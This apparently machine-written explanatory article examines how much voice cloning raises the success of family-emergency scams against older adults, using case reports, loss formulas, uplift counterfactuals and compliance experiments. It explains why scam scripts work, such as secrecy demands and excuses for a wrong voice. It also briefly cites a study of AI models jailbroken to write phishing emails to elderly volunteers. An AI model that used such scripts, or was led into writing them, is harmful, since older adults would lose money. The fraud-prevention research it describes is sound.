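# Measuring how much voice cloning raises fraud success against older adults

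## How the family-emergency call works and what a cloned voice changes

In a family-emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or claims to speak for one, and asks for money. It is also called the grandparent scam because grandparents are the usual targets. It is a type of impostor call, in which the caller pretends to be a trusted person or organization, such as a bank or the police. Victims in the United States lost over $5 million to family-emergency scams in 2025, according to a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) figure cited by Knutsson (2026) in *Grandparents are identity theft's biggest payday*.

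In the last few years, software has become able to copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, and consumer agencies now warn that a caller posing as a grandson may sound just like him. This seems sure to help the criminals, but how much is harder to tell. The fraud succeeded for years before callers could cheaply copy a voice, so any estimate has to compare the new version with the old one.

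### The call before cloning

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes online and telephone fraud complaints from the public, has received reports of the scam since 2008. In an April 2012 text that appears in East County Magazine's *The Grandparent Scam* (2012), the FBI described a call, often late at night or early in the morning, from a "grandchild" in trouble abroad after an arrest, a car accident or a mugging. The caller wanted money wired immediately and did not want the parents to know. Sometimes the "grandchild" handed the phone to an accomplice, and in other cases the victim heard only from someone posing as a police officer, lawyer or doctor.

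The foreign setting helped the criminals because it explained why the money had to be wired and why nobody could drive over and check. The Internet Crime Complaint Center's *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (2014) describes the same kind of scam, with fake embassy staff, a "bail bondsman" to receive the wire, and callers who disguised their numbers.

Later versions set the emergency closer to home. In November 2023 the FBI described callers who say a grandchild is in jail after causing a car accident, in some cases one that involved a diplomat or a pregnant woman. A second caller, posing as an attorney, then asks for bond money or legal fees and may say that a judge has imposed a gag order and the grandchild will go to jail if the grandparent tells anyone. The callers may later demand more money, claiming that someone in the accident was badly hurt or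 has died.

Scammers now have more ways to collect the money, too. Victims have wired money, mailed cash between the pages of magazines, and handed packages at their front doors to couriers, some of them ride-share drivers who may not have known what they were carrying. Gift cards and wire transfers are particularly attractive to scammers because nobody needs to show identification to collect the money, as the criminologists Thomas Blomberg and Julie Brancale point out in Scientific American's *Why Scammers Target Seniors*. Cryptocurrency and payment apps are more recent additions.

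Secrecy is probably the most important part of the story. One phone call to the grandchild's parents would usually end the fraud, and the gag order, the embarrassment and the hurry all discourage the target from making it. The FBI, which warned about couriers in July 2021, received over 650 reports of the fraud between January 2020 and June 2021, with losses of more than $13 million, or about $20,000 a report. Over 90 of those victims had money picked up from their homes, and they lost more than $3.6 million in total, about $40,000 each.

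### How it succeeded without the right voice

None of this required the caller to sound like anyone in particular. On a web page from 2012 or earlier, the US State Department explained that the caller sounds upset, claims to have only a few moments to talk, blames a cold if the listener does not quite recognise the voice, and adjusts to whatever the listener gives away. Wu, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote of callers who speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. The City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams* lists crying and a broken nose among the excuses. An ordinary phone call also helps the caller because it carries only part of the sound of a voice. The caller opens with what HuffPost described as a greeting and a question, without a name, and the listener fills in the name.

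Susan Donald's case shows most of this. Donald, a widow in San Diego and a former tax preparer, told her story in *FBI and Grandmother Bring Down Crime Ring, Part 1*, a podcast episode from AARP, the American organisation for people over 50. Early in the Covid pandemic, she got a call from a "private caller". She normally screened her calls, but she answered because a few of her old tax clients showed up that way. A frightened young man called her Grandma and said he had hit a woman with his car. She asked whether it was Brandon, her 18-year-old grandson, who was in Texas recovering from addiction, and told him that his voice sounded different. He said he had a cold and was on his way to the doctor for it when the accident happened.

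A calm, middle-aged "attorney" then took over, asked for $9,000, and told her the arrangement would fall through if she mentioned it to anyone. He instructed her to say the money was for home improvements if the credit union asked, but nobody did. The trip took less than half an hour. The attorney stayed on the line until a woman in a Covid mask had collected the cash at the screen door. When the attorney hung up, Donald understood almost at once what had happened. On the same day, 30 miles up the coast, another grandparent gave a courier $9,000 for a granddaughter's bail, and later wired $42,000 and then $57,000 more.

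Susan Donald noticed that the voice was wrong, said so, and paid anyway, so the scam can work without a matching voice. The voice may still matter, because podcasts about losing $9,000 leave out the people who noticed the wrong voice and hung up. There may be a great many of them for every victim like Donald. If a better voice would have kept them on the line, cloning could make the scam succeed more often.

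It also matters for measurement that the "grandson" spoke only at the start of her call. A stranger then named the price, gave the instructions and kept her company until the courier left, and she didn't know what his voice should sound like. In a call like this, the relative's voice has to be convincing only until the stranger takes over. When a caller posing as a lawyer or doctor makes the whole call, there is no relative's voice to copy.

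### What a voice clone is

A voice clone is artificial speech made to sound like a particular real person. Developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers to learn the general patterns of human speech, such as how sounds run together, where people pause and how pitch moves. The model then needs only a short sample of one person's speech to capture that person's distinctive features, such as pitch, accent and tone colour. It can then produce sentences in that voice that the person never spoke.

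The sample can be so short because of this division of labour. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of the security company Pindrop, says in AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026) that cloning a voice for a scam took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and takes three seconds now. Moran's *The phone call that sounds exactly like your grandchild* (2026) traces the three-second figure to 2023 research, and the Florida Attorney General's Office says scammers need less than five seconds.

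These figures describe how little speech the software needs to produce a copy. They don't measure whether a mother would accept the copy as her daughter, which is a much harder test. Longer samples generally give better copies, and a criminal who finds a few public videos can use more than three seconds. But if the sample is of someone chatting in a holiday video, the software has to fill in much of how that person sounds when sobbing. Crying also makes any voice harder to judge, which is why callers used it before voice cloning.

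### A clip, a converted voice, an automated caller

Artificial speech can enter a scam call in quite different ways, and people often speak of them as one thing.

The simplest way to use a cloned voice is to prepare a short clip. The criminals decide beforehand what the relative will say, generate the audio, and play it when the target picks up. A clip cannot answer questions, which would ruin most conversations. This matters much less in the family-emergency call, because the relative in the traditional version is hysterical, says a few words and passes the phone to a supposed lawyer.

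With live voice conversion, a human impostor speaks and software makes them sound like the relative as the conversation goes on. Unlike a recorded clip, this lets the impostor respond to doubts, repeat a pet name the grandmother lets slip, and stay on the line. But the impostor still cannot answer a question that only the real relative could, which is the idea behind a family passphrase.

In an automated AI call, a language model composes the replies and a synthetic voice speaks them, with no person on the criminals' end. The voice need not resemble anyone the target knows. Balasubramaniyan's team had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years and knew the voices of its 12 employees. In 2024, AI-generated voices replaced theirs.

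The clip and the converted voice copy a person, while the automated caller saves labour. The total money lost is the number of calls times the share that succeed times the average payment. Copying a grandson's voice should affect the share that succeed, and perhaps the average payment. Automation mainly affects the number of calls, so it could multiply losses even if a given grandmother is no more likely to pay. Criminals can also combine the two by giving an automated caller a cloned voice. Attributing a rise in losses to "AI voices" therefore doesn't identify which of these happened, and only the copying bears on whether a familiar voice is more persuasive than an unfamiliar one.

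CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises a warning about "grandkid" scams that the FTC published in November 2026. Most of it would have been familiar in 2012. A supposed grandchild needs money for bail or car repairs, the caller tries to cause panic and demands secrecy, and details from social media, such as where relatives live, make the story believable. Victims now send the money by wire service, cryptocurrency or payment app, or buy gift cards and read out the numbers on the back. The new element is that scammers can imitate a relative's voice or fake a video, so neither proves who is calling, and the FTC advises checking with the family through a separate contact. The warning, as summarised, contains no estimate of how often scammers use these techniques.

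### Sharon Brightwell's call

The evidence that scammers use cloned voices in these calls comes largely from victims. Sharon Brightwell, a 69-year-old retired music teacher in Dover, Florida, is among the best known. She lost $15,000 in July 2025; the AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* dates the incident to 9 July. The Tampa television station WFLA first reported the case in *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), and later accounts from other outlets differ. A call like this succeeds only if the target answers, believes the caller, agrees to pay and completes the payment.

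Reports differ on the number that called the Dover woman. WFLA reported that it looked like her daughter's, but AARP's later account described it as unfamiliar. Fox 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* reported that the caller explained the different number by saying that the authorities had taken the daughter's phone.

The caller, a young woman, was sobbing and said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. In AARP's account, she also said that she had broken her nose. Brightwell had no doubt that the caller was her daughter. "I know my daughter's cry," she told WFLA.

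A man came on the line and wanted $15,000 in cash to release the daughter. He posed as an attorney according to WFLA, a public defender according to Fox 13 and a police officer according to AARP. The woman agreed to pay. According to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*, when he asked whether she could manage it, she told him not really, but yes.

*Payment completed.* The man told her not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying that could affect her daughter's credit. She withdrew the cash, put it in a box and gave it to a driver who came to the house.

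In a second call, the caller said that the unborn child had died and that the family would not sue in return for another $30,000. This demand failed because someone located the real daughter, who was at work. Accounts differ on how she was found, but none describes anyone recognizing the voice as fake. WFLA credits the grandson and a family friend, who phoned Brightwell with her daughter on the line. AARP reports that the grandson found his mother with a locator app, and The Independent reports that he texted her on her lunch break.

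It is less certain that the voice was cloned than the headlines suggest. WFLA's article attributes the claim to the family, who believe the criminals took the daughter's voice from videos on Facebook or other social media. The daughter wrote on a fundraising page that the copy sounded exactly like her, but she was at work when the call came, and none of the reports mentions a recording. Fox 13 noted that detectives had "not publicly confirmed the use of AI", and the AI Incident Database lists the cloning as alleged.

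The strongest evidence that the voice was cloned is Brightwell's certainty, but this is weak evidence. The State Department page from 2012 or earlier already noted that victims often report being sure they had spoken to their actual relative. The rest of her call closely follows the FBI's 2023 description, which includes the pregnant woman, the courier and the death that brings the second demand, and doesn't mention cloning. The broken nose is also on Albuquerque's list of excuses for a voice that sounds wrong. A caller with a good clone would have had little need for that excuse, though criminals might well keep using it anyway. On the other hand, unlike Donald, Brightwell didn't report that the voice ever seemed off and needed explaining. The voice could plausibly have been a clone, or a young woman sobbing convincingly.

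Even if the voice was a very good clone, it may not have caused Brightwell's $15,000 loss. She might also have paid a sobbing stranger, as Donald paid a young man with a cold. The scam already worked without cloned voices, so the question is how much they add to its success.

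## Defining the uplift: compared with what, and at which stage of the call

The uplift from a cloned voice is the extra fraud success it causes, compared with the same attempt made without one. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a single victim without the clone, which researchers call the counterfactual. Sharon Brightwell received one call, and we can't know how she would have responded that day to a different voice. An estimate therefore has to compare groups of calls, and the result depends on which calls go into the comparison group and which stage of the call counts as success.

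### From calls to losses

Splitting the success rate into the stages of the call gives a fuller formula for the money lost:

Expected loss = calls made × share answered × share of those who believe × share of believers who agree to pay × share of those payments completed × average amount

Each share covers only the people who reached the previous stage, so multiplying the four shares gives the share of all calls that end in a payment.

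In an example with invented figures, criminals make 1,000 family-emergency calls without voice cloning. People answer 300 of them (30%), 30 of those people (10%) believe the story, and 15 of the believers (50%) agree to pay. Of the 15 payments, 60% go through, so 9 calls succeed. If the average payment is $10,000, the criminals take $90,000.

Now suppose the criminals have a clone of the right relative's voice for every call, and it doubles belief from 10% to 20% without changing anything else. Then 60 people believe, 30 agree, 18 pay, and the criminals take $180,000. They would also have taken $180,000 by making 2,000 calls without clones, so we cannot tell from the total alone which of the two happened.

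Criminals will not have a clone for every call, because they need a recording of the relative and must know which older adult that person is related to. If they have clones for 250 of the 1,000 calls, those calls produce 4.5 successes on average and the other 750 produce 6.75. The total is 11.25, which is 1.25 times the original 9. In general, if a clone multiplies success by R and criminals use one in a share s of calls, the overall ratio is 1 + s × (R − 1).

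This example also shows that cloned voices do not cause every successful scam that involves them. Of the 11.25 successes, 4.5 (40%) involved a clone, but 2.25 of those would have happened anyway. The attributable share, meaning the part of losses that would not have occurred without the cloned voice, is 2.25 out of 11.25, or 20%. Even if crime reports identified every cloned voice, counting the scams that involved one would overstate the effect of cloning by a factor of two here.

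### Where the voice can act

A cloned voice can't get the target to answer the phone, because the target hears it only after picking up. A disguised number can help, but callers were already disguising their numbers by 2014. Voicemail is a possible exception, since a message in a grandson's voice might get the target to call back.

A clone has the most room to help at the belief stage. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook for reviewing medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out that a ratio of two probabilities cannot exceed 1 divided by the starting probability. In the invented example, belief starts at 10% and could in principle rise tenfold, while completed payments start at 60% and could rise by a factor of 1.67 at most.

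Doubling the number of believers may not double the number of victims. The 30 people who believed the ordinary caller did so even though the voice was wrong, so they may be unusually trusting or unusually frightened. Susan Donald, for example, would count as a believer with or without a clone. The 30 whom only a clone convinces are probably warier. If only 30% of these extra believers agree to pay, instead of 50%, then 24 people agree, 14.4 pay on average, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. The ratio could also rise above 2 if hearing the right voice makes people so certain that they are harder to talk out of paying.

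The later stages depend less on the relative's voice, since a stranger usually handles them. The victim's savings limit the amount lost, and whether the payment goes through depends on the bank, the courier and whether somebody reaches the real relative in time. A better copy of the daughter's voice would not have made the second demand on Brightwell succeed. A clone could still raise the amount lost if it keeps a victim convinced through a second or third request.

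Automation lets fraudsters make more calls, but voice cloning alone doesn't. It may reduce the number of calls, because finding a recording and matching it to a grandparent takes time. When someone posing as a lawyer makes the whole call, the ratio for that call is 1.

### What would have happened instead

One possible counterfactual is the same script in a stranger's voice. In the example, that means comparing 18 successes with 9. This comparison isolates the effect of the voice. The compliance ratio expresses it as the compliance rate with a cloned voice divided by the rate with the same call in another voice. The compliance rate is the share of people who do, or say they would do, what the caller asks.

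The measured uplift also depends on which voice the clone is compared with. If the comparison is a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in the family, the difference comes from the resemblance alone. If it is a human actor, the difference also reflects how convincingly the software sobs compared with the actor. Criminals without cloning would use a human, so the actor is the better comparison for measuring how much cloning has changed fraud success, while the anonymous synthetic voice is better for learning why cloning has an effect.

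Another possibility is that without AI the call would have cost too much to make. Then all 18 successes count as extra, including the 9 in which any voice would have worked. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) give some support to this view in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. Alongside a survey experiment on AI voices, they calculated that scam calls by human operators lose money at US wages, while calls by several AI voice models appear to be profitable. They attribute the main present risk to the economics of automation, not to greater persuasiveness.

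But scam callers don't have to earn US wages. In an online comment, Heiding wrote that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, though he expects that to change in the coming years. A gang with cheap labour would have made the calls without AI. The savings from AI also come mostly from automating the conversation, which works in any voice. A cloned voice lowers costs in a narrower way, perhaps by letting a gang impersonate a grandson without employing someone who sounds like a young American.

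The criminals might also have spent the same hours on a different scam. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they would otherwise have posed as bank staff in 1,000 calls and collected 12 payments of the same size. Then the clone adds 6 successes. Without cloning, a gang that wants money and knows roughly what each scam brings in would run the most profitable one. If that isn't the ordinary family-emergency call, it brings in more than that call does, so the uplift measured against it is smaller than the uplift measured against a stranger's voice.

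| Without the clone, the criminals would have made… | Successes without it | Successes with it | Extra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same calls in a stranger's voice | 9 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| no calls | 0 | 18 | 18 | undefined |
| bank-impostor calls | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

*Invented figures, per 1,000 calls.*

The uplift also depends on whose losses the study counts. If the bank calls would have reached mostly younger people, total fraud rises by only 6 cases, but fraud against older adults rises by nearly 18.

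Results from real experiments also depend on the comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes an email trial with 101 participants in which 12% of a control group clicked on the link, against 54% of those who received messages from human experts and 54% of those who received fully automated AI messages. The click rate for the AI messages was 4.5 times the control group's and the same as the experts'. With about 25 people in each group, the percentages are rough, but a larger trial would still require choosing between these comparisons.

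### How studies of AI misuse frame the comparison

Researchers who study AI misuse have faced this problem in other areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term marginal risk for the risk that AI models anyone can download add beyond closed models or older technology. Its framework requires an analyst to describe the threat and the existing risk and defences before looking for evidence that the technology adds anything. The baseline can be the status quo or a hypothetical, so any of the three counterfactuals above can serve as long as the analyst says which one applies.

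They then checked seven earlier analyses, each of a different type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. For voice-cloning scams, they looked at a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone, which identified the threat clearly but made almost no direct comparison with other technologies that could serve the same purpose. Even a simple comparison would have had to include a stranger who pretends to be a relative without voice cloning and blames a cold for sounding different.

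*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published equivalent of the loss formula. It breaks misuse into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from each success. Multiplying attackers by attempts gives the equivalent of "calls made". The method is to estimate every term without AI, using historical rates and past cases, and then ask experts how AI of a given ability would change it. The paper also distinguishes capability uplift, where attacks get better, from throughput uplift, where there are more of them. In the family-emergency scam, the copied voice mainly adds capability uplift, and the automated caller mainly adds throughput uplift.

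The distinction may matter a great deal in practice. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the rise. These estimates are tentative and concern hacking, so they don't show how large the effect is in phone fraud, but they are a reason not to assume that the whole effect comes through one factor.

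Some models assume that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through a case of novices trying to make a dangerous pathogen, defines uplift as a difference in risk and fixes the number of attempts per year. This simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out any attempts that people make only because AI is available. A phone fraud model with the same assumption would include the effect of a familiar voice but leave out any extra calls that scammers make because calling is cheaper.

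Other researchers measure uplift directly, with randomised trials. Typically they give one group access to an AI tool, leave a control group with ordinary internet access, and compare how well the two groups do at a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological dangers, warns that a clean control group is hard to arrange. Search engines now include AI, and participants can use a chatbot at home.

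Participants in the usual uplift study stand in for the attacker, so the result measures how much better the attacker becomes, whereas participants in a trial of cloned voices are the people who pick up the phone. The trial can measure how often listeners believe a caller and agree to pay, but the researchers set the number of calls, so it can't show whether cloning leads criminals to make more. The control group is also a problem, because older people who have heard warnings about cloned voices may now distrust a stranger's voice more than they would have in 2012.

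The word "uplift" can also mislead by suggesting that the effect must be positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative, and notes that leading AI organisations use "uplift" in contradictory ways. A negative result is quite possible here, because a grandmother who accepts a cold as the reason for a strange voice might be more disturbed by a voice that is nearly her grandson's but has odd pauses. The paper recommends that every study state the population, task, setting and version of AI to which its findings apply. For a cloned voice, that would include the listeners' ages, whose voice it was, how much recorded speech was used to make the copy, and what voice the control group heard.

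### Risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

Once the comparison is chosen, there are three common ways to express the result. Statisticians use "risk" for the probability of an event, whether or not the event is bad. In the invented example, 30 of the 300 people who answer an ordinary call believe it, and 60 of the 300 who answer a cloned-voice call believe it.

The risk difference is 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 20% ÷ 10% = 2. The odds ratio uses odds, meaning the number of people who believe divided by the number who don't. The odds are 30 to 270, or 0.111, without the clone and 60 to 240, or 0.25, with it, so the odds ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.111 = 2.25.

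A ratio alone does not show how many more people are harmed. *What's the Risk* compares a risk that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% with one that rises from 45% to 90%. Both risks double, but the first increase adds one victim per thousand people and the second adds 450. The risk difference also depends on whether it is measured per answered call or per call made. In the example, the clone raises the rate of completed fraud from 3% to 6% of answered calls, a difference of 3 percentage points. It raises the rate from 0.9% to 1.8% of all calls made, a difference of 0.9 points, so the criminals gain one additional victim for about every 111 cloned calls they make.

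Odds ratios cause the most trouble because people read them as "times more likely". They appear often in scam research because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. When the outcome is common, an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the risk ratio, sometimes much larger. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* cites a trial of subsidies for malaria tests in which 73.8% of people with the subsidy and 51% of those without it got tested. The risk ratio is 1.45, but the odds ratio is 2.7.

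Converting one into the other requires the baseline rate p, which is the probability of the event in the comparison group. The baseline odds are p / (1 − p). Multiplying them by the odds ratio (OR) gives the odds in the other group, turning those odds back into a probability gives p × OR / (1 − p + p × OR), and dividing by p leaves the risk ratio (RR):

RR = OR / (1 − p + p × OR)

With an odds ratio of 3 and a baseline rate of 20%, the risk ratio is 3 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 2.14, so the call is about twice as likely to succeed, not three times. The same odds ratio gives a risk ratio of 2.94 at a baseline of 1% and 1.5 at a baseline of 50%. By a common rule, the two measures are close enough when the outcome occurs in 10% of people or fewer. But at a 10% baseline, an odds ratio of 3 is a risk ratio of 2.5, so the rule is rather loose for large effects.

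The formula is exact for a simple comparison of two groups, but only approximate when researchers adjust the odds ratio for age, education and other differences between people, as they often do. According to *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, it tends to exaggerate the effect when the outcome is common and the baseline varies a lot from person to person.

The baseline also matters when applying an experimental result to real calls. In a survey, a fifth of participants might say they would comply, whereas in the invented example fewer than 1% of real calls succeed. If the odds ratio of 3 also holds for real calls, the risk ratio rises from 2.14 to about 2.95, rather than staying at 2.14 as it would if the risk ratio were constant. Statisticians disagree about which measure is more stable, and nobody has measured this for scam calls. A study that reports the plain percentages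 for both groups at least lets readers calculate the result either way.

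## How often older adults comply with impostor calls, and what raises the risk

Estimating the number of victims from the ratio by which cloning raises fraud success requires a baseline, the rate at which older adults comply with impostor calls that don't use a cloned voice. Criminals don't report their failed calls, and surveys count only victims who recognised the fraud, remember it and will admit to it. One group of researchers avoided both problems by making the calls themselves.

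### A fictitious agency contacts 644 people

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues posed as an invented government body, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older people around Chicago in late 2021. The researchers were from Rush University Medical Center and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the educational arm of the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

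The 644 participants belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which began recruiting older people in the area in 1997 and gives them yearly clinical and cognitive assessments. They had an average age of 85.6 and an average of 16 years of education. About 78% were women, and 92% were White. The researchers did not ask them to consent to this experiment because asking would have undermined it. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers planned to explain it to everyone afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted those sessions.

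In October and November the researchers posted each person two letters about a possible breach of their account, with a free phone number and a website for confirming their details. They emailed the same message to the 223 people whose email addresses they had. A live agent also tried to phone everyone twice. The agent mentioned suspicious activity on a file that affected the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked whether they had authorised the change.

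The agent reached 125 people on the first attempt and 61 more on the second, and another 17 called the free number themselves, for a total of 203 people, or 31.5% of the sample. Of these, 97 became suspicious and gave nothing away. The other 106 complied by the researchers' definition, which they call "conversion". They were 16.4% of the whole sample and 52% of the people reached. Because only 203 people were reached, the true compliance rate among people reached could be anywhere from about 45% to 59%.

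People who called in had already taken the letter or email seriously enough to call, and they complied more often (12 of 17) than people who answered a call (94 of 186). More than two-thirds of the sample never spoke to the agent, so not answering protected more people than scepticism did.

### What counted as compliance

The 52% compliance rate rests on a broad definition, under which someone who politely said "No, I haven't moved" and hung up would have counted as complying. A participant counted as a conversion after doing any one of three things: talking to the agent without scepticism, confirming that they had not changed their account, name or address, or giving the last four digits of their Social Security number. Scepticism meant refusing to cooperate or to let the agent record the call, questioning the caller's intentions, or asking what the task force was.

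Rates are much lower under stricter definitions. About 12% of the whole sample gave the agent personal information, and close to 5% gave the Social Security digits. Among the people reached, the rates were roughly 38% and 15%.

The choice of definition matters for cloned voices because a compliance ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the starting rate. For each definition, the table shows this limit and the ratio that would result if a clone tripled the odds of compliance. The tripling is an invented figure.

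| What the person did | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 reached | Highest possible ratio | Ratio if a clone tripled the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as a conversion | 16.4% | 52% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Gave personal information | 12% | 38% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gave Social Security digits | just under 5% | 15% | 6.5 | 2.3 |

In the same experiment, a cloned voice therefore has little room to raise the success rate if the researchers count mild cooperation as success, but a lot of room if they count only costly acts.

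### From a government agency to a grandchild

None of the 203 people paid anything. Giving a stranger four digits is risky but costs nothing at the time, whereas Susan Donald had to drive to her credit union and withdraw $9,000. The share of answered family-emergency calls that end in a payment is almost certainly far below 52%. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment falls victim to financial fraud each year. The estimate comes from a review that combined 12 interview surveys, all with a moderate or high risk of bias, and probably misses many victims. Still, if half of answered impostor calls led to a loss, the yearly figure would be higher unless most older people hardly ever answered one.

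Yu and colleagues argue that their estimate is probably too low, because real criminals pose as agencies that exist and put far more pressure on their targets, and because the participants were unusually well educated. These are good reasons to expect more people to hand over information in a real government-impostor scam, but we can't infer from them how many would hand over cash for a grandson's bail.

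A family-emergency scam also requires the target to have a suitable relative. A government impostor can call anyone of retirement age, but a caller posing as a grandson will fail with people who have no grandson or whose grandson is with them. This lowers the success rate of random calls and makes it more useful to know about the family beforehand.

The experiment resembles only part of the family-emergency call. The agent was a stranger with an official manner, much like the "attorney" who took over Donald's call and stayed until the courier left, so the experiment is a fair guide to how older people respond to that sort of caller. It included nothing like the opening of the call, where a cloned voice would have most of its effect.

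The sample limits how widely the result applies, too. Most participants lived in retirement communities, retirement homes or subsidised housing, and hardly any were in their sixties, although crime statistics on older adults usually start at age 60. The calls were also made in 2021, before most public warnings about cloned voices.

### A test with emails

Phishing emails involve no voice, so they offer a rough comparison with impostor calls. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. Each person received one to three emails, with unique links that let the researchers see who clicked. Twelve people did, which is 11% of the volunteers and 4.5% of the messages. With so few people, the true share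 of volunteers could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

Clicking a link is an early step in a fraud, closer to believing a caller than to paying one. At least one of the emails offered a free coffee, which required very little of the reader. But the volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received several within a few days, which probably made them more careful than usual. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

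Heiding and Lermen had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so the 11% doesn't show what AI added. The Chicago experiment is a loose comparison. Yu and colleagues emailed 223 participants, of whom 143 opened the message and 8 (3.6%) clicked the link. But the two groups differed in age and familiarity with computers, and the emails made different offers. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

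The gap between the 11% and the 54% who clicked on fully automated messages in the 101-person trial also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool, because the AI in that trial had tailored its messages to each recipient.

The Chicago experiment used the same story and the same fictitious agency by phone and by email. By phone, 16.4% of the sample complied, while 3.6% of those emailed clicked. A live voice seems to work much better than text, although some people who complied by phone had only answered a question. If so, much of an impostor call's persuasive power comes from having a person on the line, regardless of whose voice people think they hear.

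### Cognition and knowledge of scams

Yu and colleagues used the yearly assessments to compare the people who complied with those who became sceptical. The sceptics scored as more aware of scams, averaging 2.25 against the compliers' 2.55 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean less awareness. They also averaged 80% on a test of financial literacy, against 73% for the compliers.

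Each gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. At that size, a randomly chosen sceptic would score better than a randomly chosen complier about 61% of the time. The difference is real across a population, but it poorly predicts what any one older adult will do.

General cognition was a weaker predictor of compliance. The sceptics had the highest average score, but the clearest difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, was between them and the people who never came to the phone. When the researchers left out the 82 participants with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant, but the compliers still had the lowest scam awareness.

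People with dementia were less likely to speak to the agent but more likely to comply once they did. The agent spoke to 19 of the 82 participants with dementia (23%), and 15 of those 19 complied (79%). It spoke to 184 of the 562 participants without dementia (33%), and 91 of those 184 complied (49%). The two differences nearly cancelled out, so overall compliance was 18% among participants with dementia and 16% among those without. Comparing only these overall rates would miss the higher compliance among people with dementia who spoke to the agent, although 19 people are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

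The Japanese study *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021) supports part of this. The researchers interviewed 50 older people with cognitive decline and 51 without. Among those with decline, people who scored higher on a general cognitive test tended to be more vulnerable to scams, with a one standard deviation higher score associated with 0.46 standard deviations more vulnerability. They suggest that people with mild decline can still follow a scammer's story but judge it less well, whereas people with severe decline may not follow it at all. The Chicago figures fit the idea that impairment can keep people out of a scam, but not that it protects them once they are talking to a scammer.

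The Japanese result needs some caution because it rests on self-reports. The researchers began with nine statements, such as "I pick up the phone as soon as I get a call" and "I am confident that I will not be scammed". The answers had an internal consistency of only 0.34, where researchers usually want at least 0.7, and the team cut the list to six. They also used a statistical procedure to choose among 20 possible predictors with only 50 people in the group, which often produces patterns that don't recur.

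*The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 people aged 60 and over in southern Ontario and compared the 51 who said they had fallen for some kind of fraud with the rest. Victims rated their own language, memory and attention lower than non-victims did, by 0.65 of a standard deviation overall. The fraud itself may explain part of this gap, because losing money to a swindler gives people a reason to doubt their memory.

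The paper also contains an error that greatly overstates the importance of cognition. It states that each 10-point fall in the cognition score made a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim. But its own odds ratio of 0.93 per point means that a 10-point fall multiplies the odds by about 2.1 (1 ÷ 0.93¹⁰), with a plausible range from 1.2 to 3.6. For a person at the sample's average risk of 34%, multiplying the odds by 2.1 raises the risk to about 52%, which is 1.5 times as high.

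### Emotion and haste

Family-emergency calls work by frightening people, but none of the studies above frightened participants. The Chicago agent was polite and applied no pressure. Yang, Zhang and Yu's 2024 editorial, *Age differences in trust and fraud*, cites a 2018 paper by Kircanski and colleagues whose title gives its conclusion, that emotional arousal may increase susceptibility to fraud in older and younger adults. If that is right, the effect of fear and excitement is not specific to older adults, and a compliance rate measured with a calm caller understates the rate a frantic caller could achieve.

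The editorial also describes research in which older people's better understanding of emotions helped them resist investment fraud, perhaps because they could spot emotional warning signs. This probably doesn't help against a caller posing as a sobbing grandchild, because strong emotion is suspicious in an investment pitch but expected from someone who has just crashed his car.

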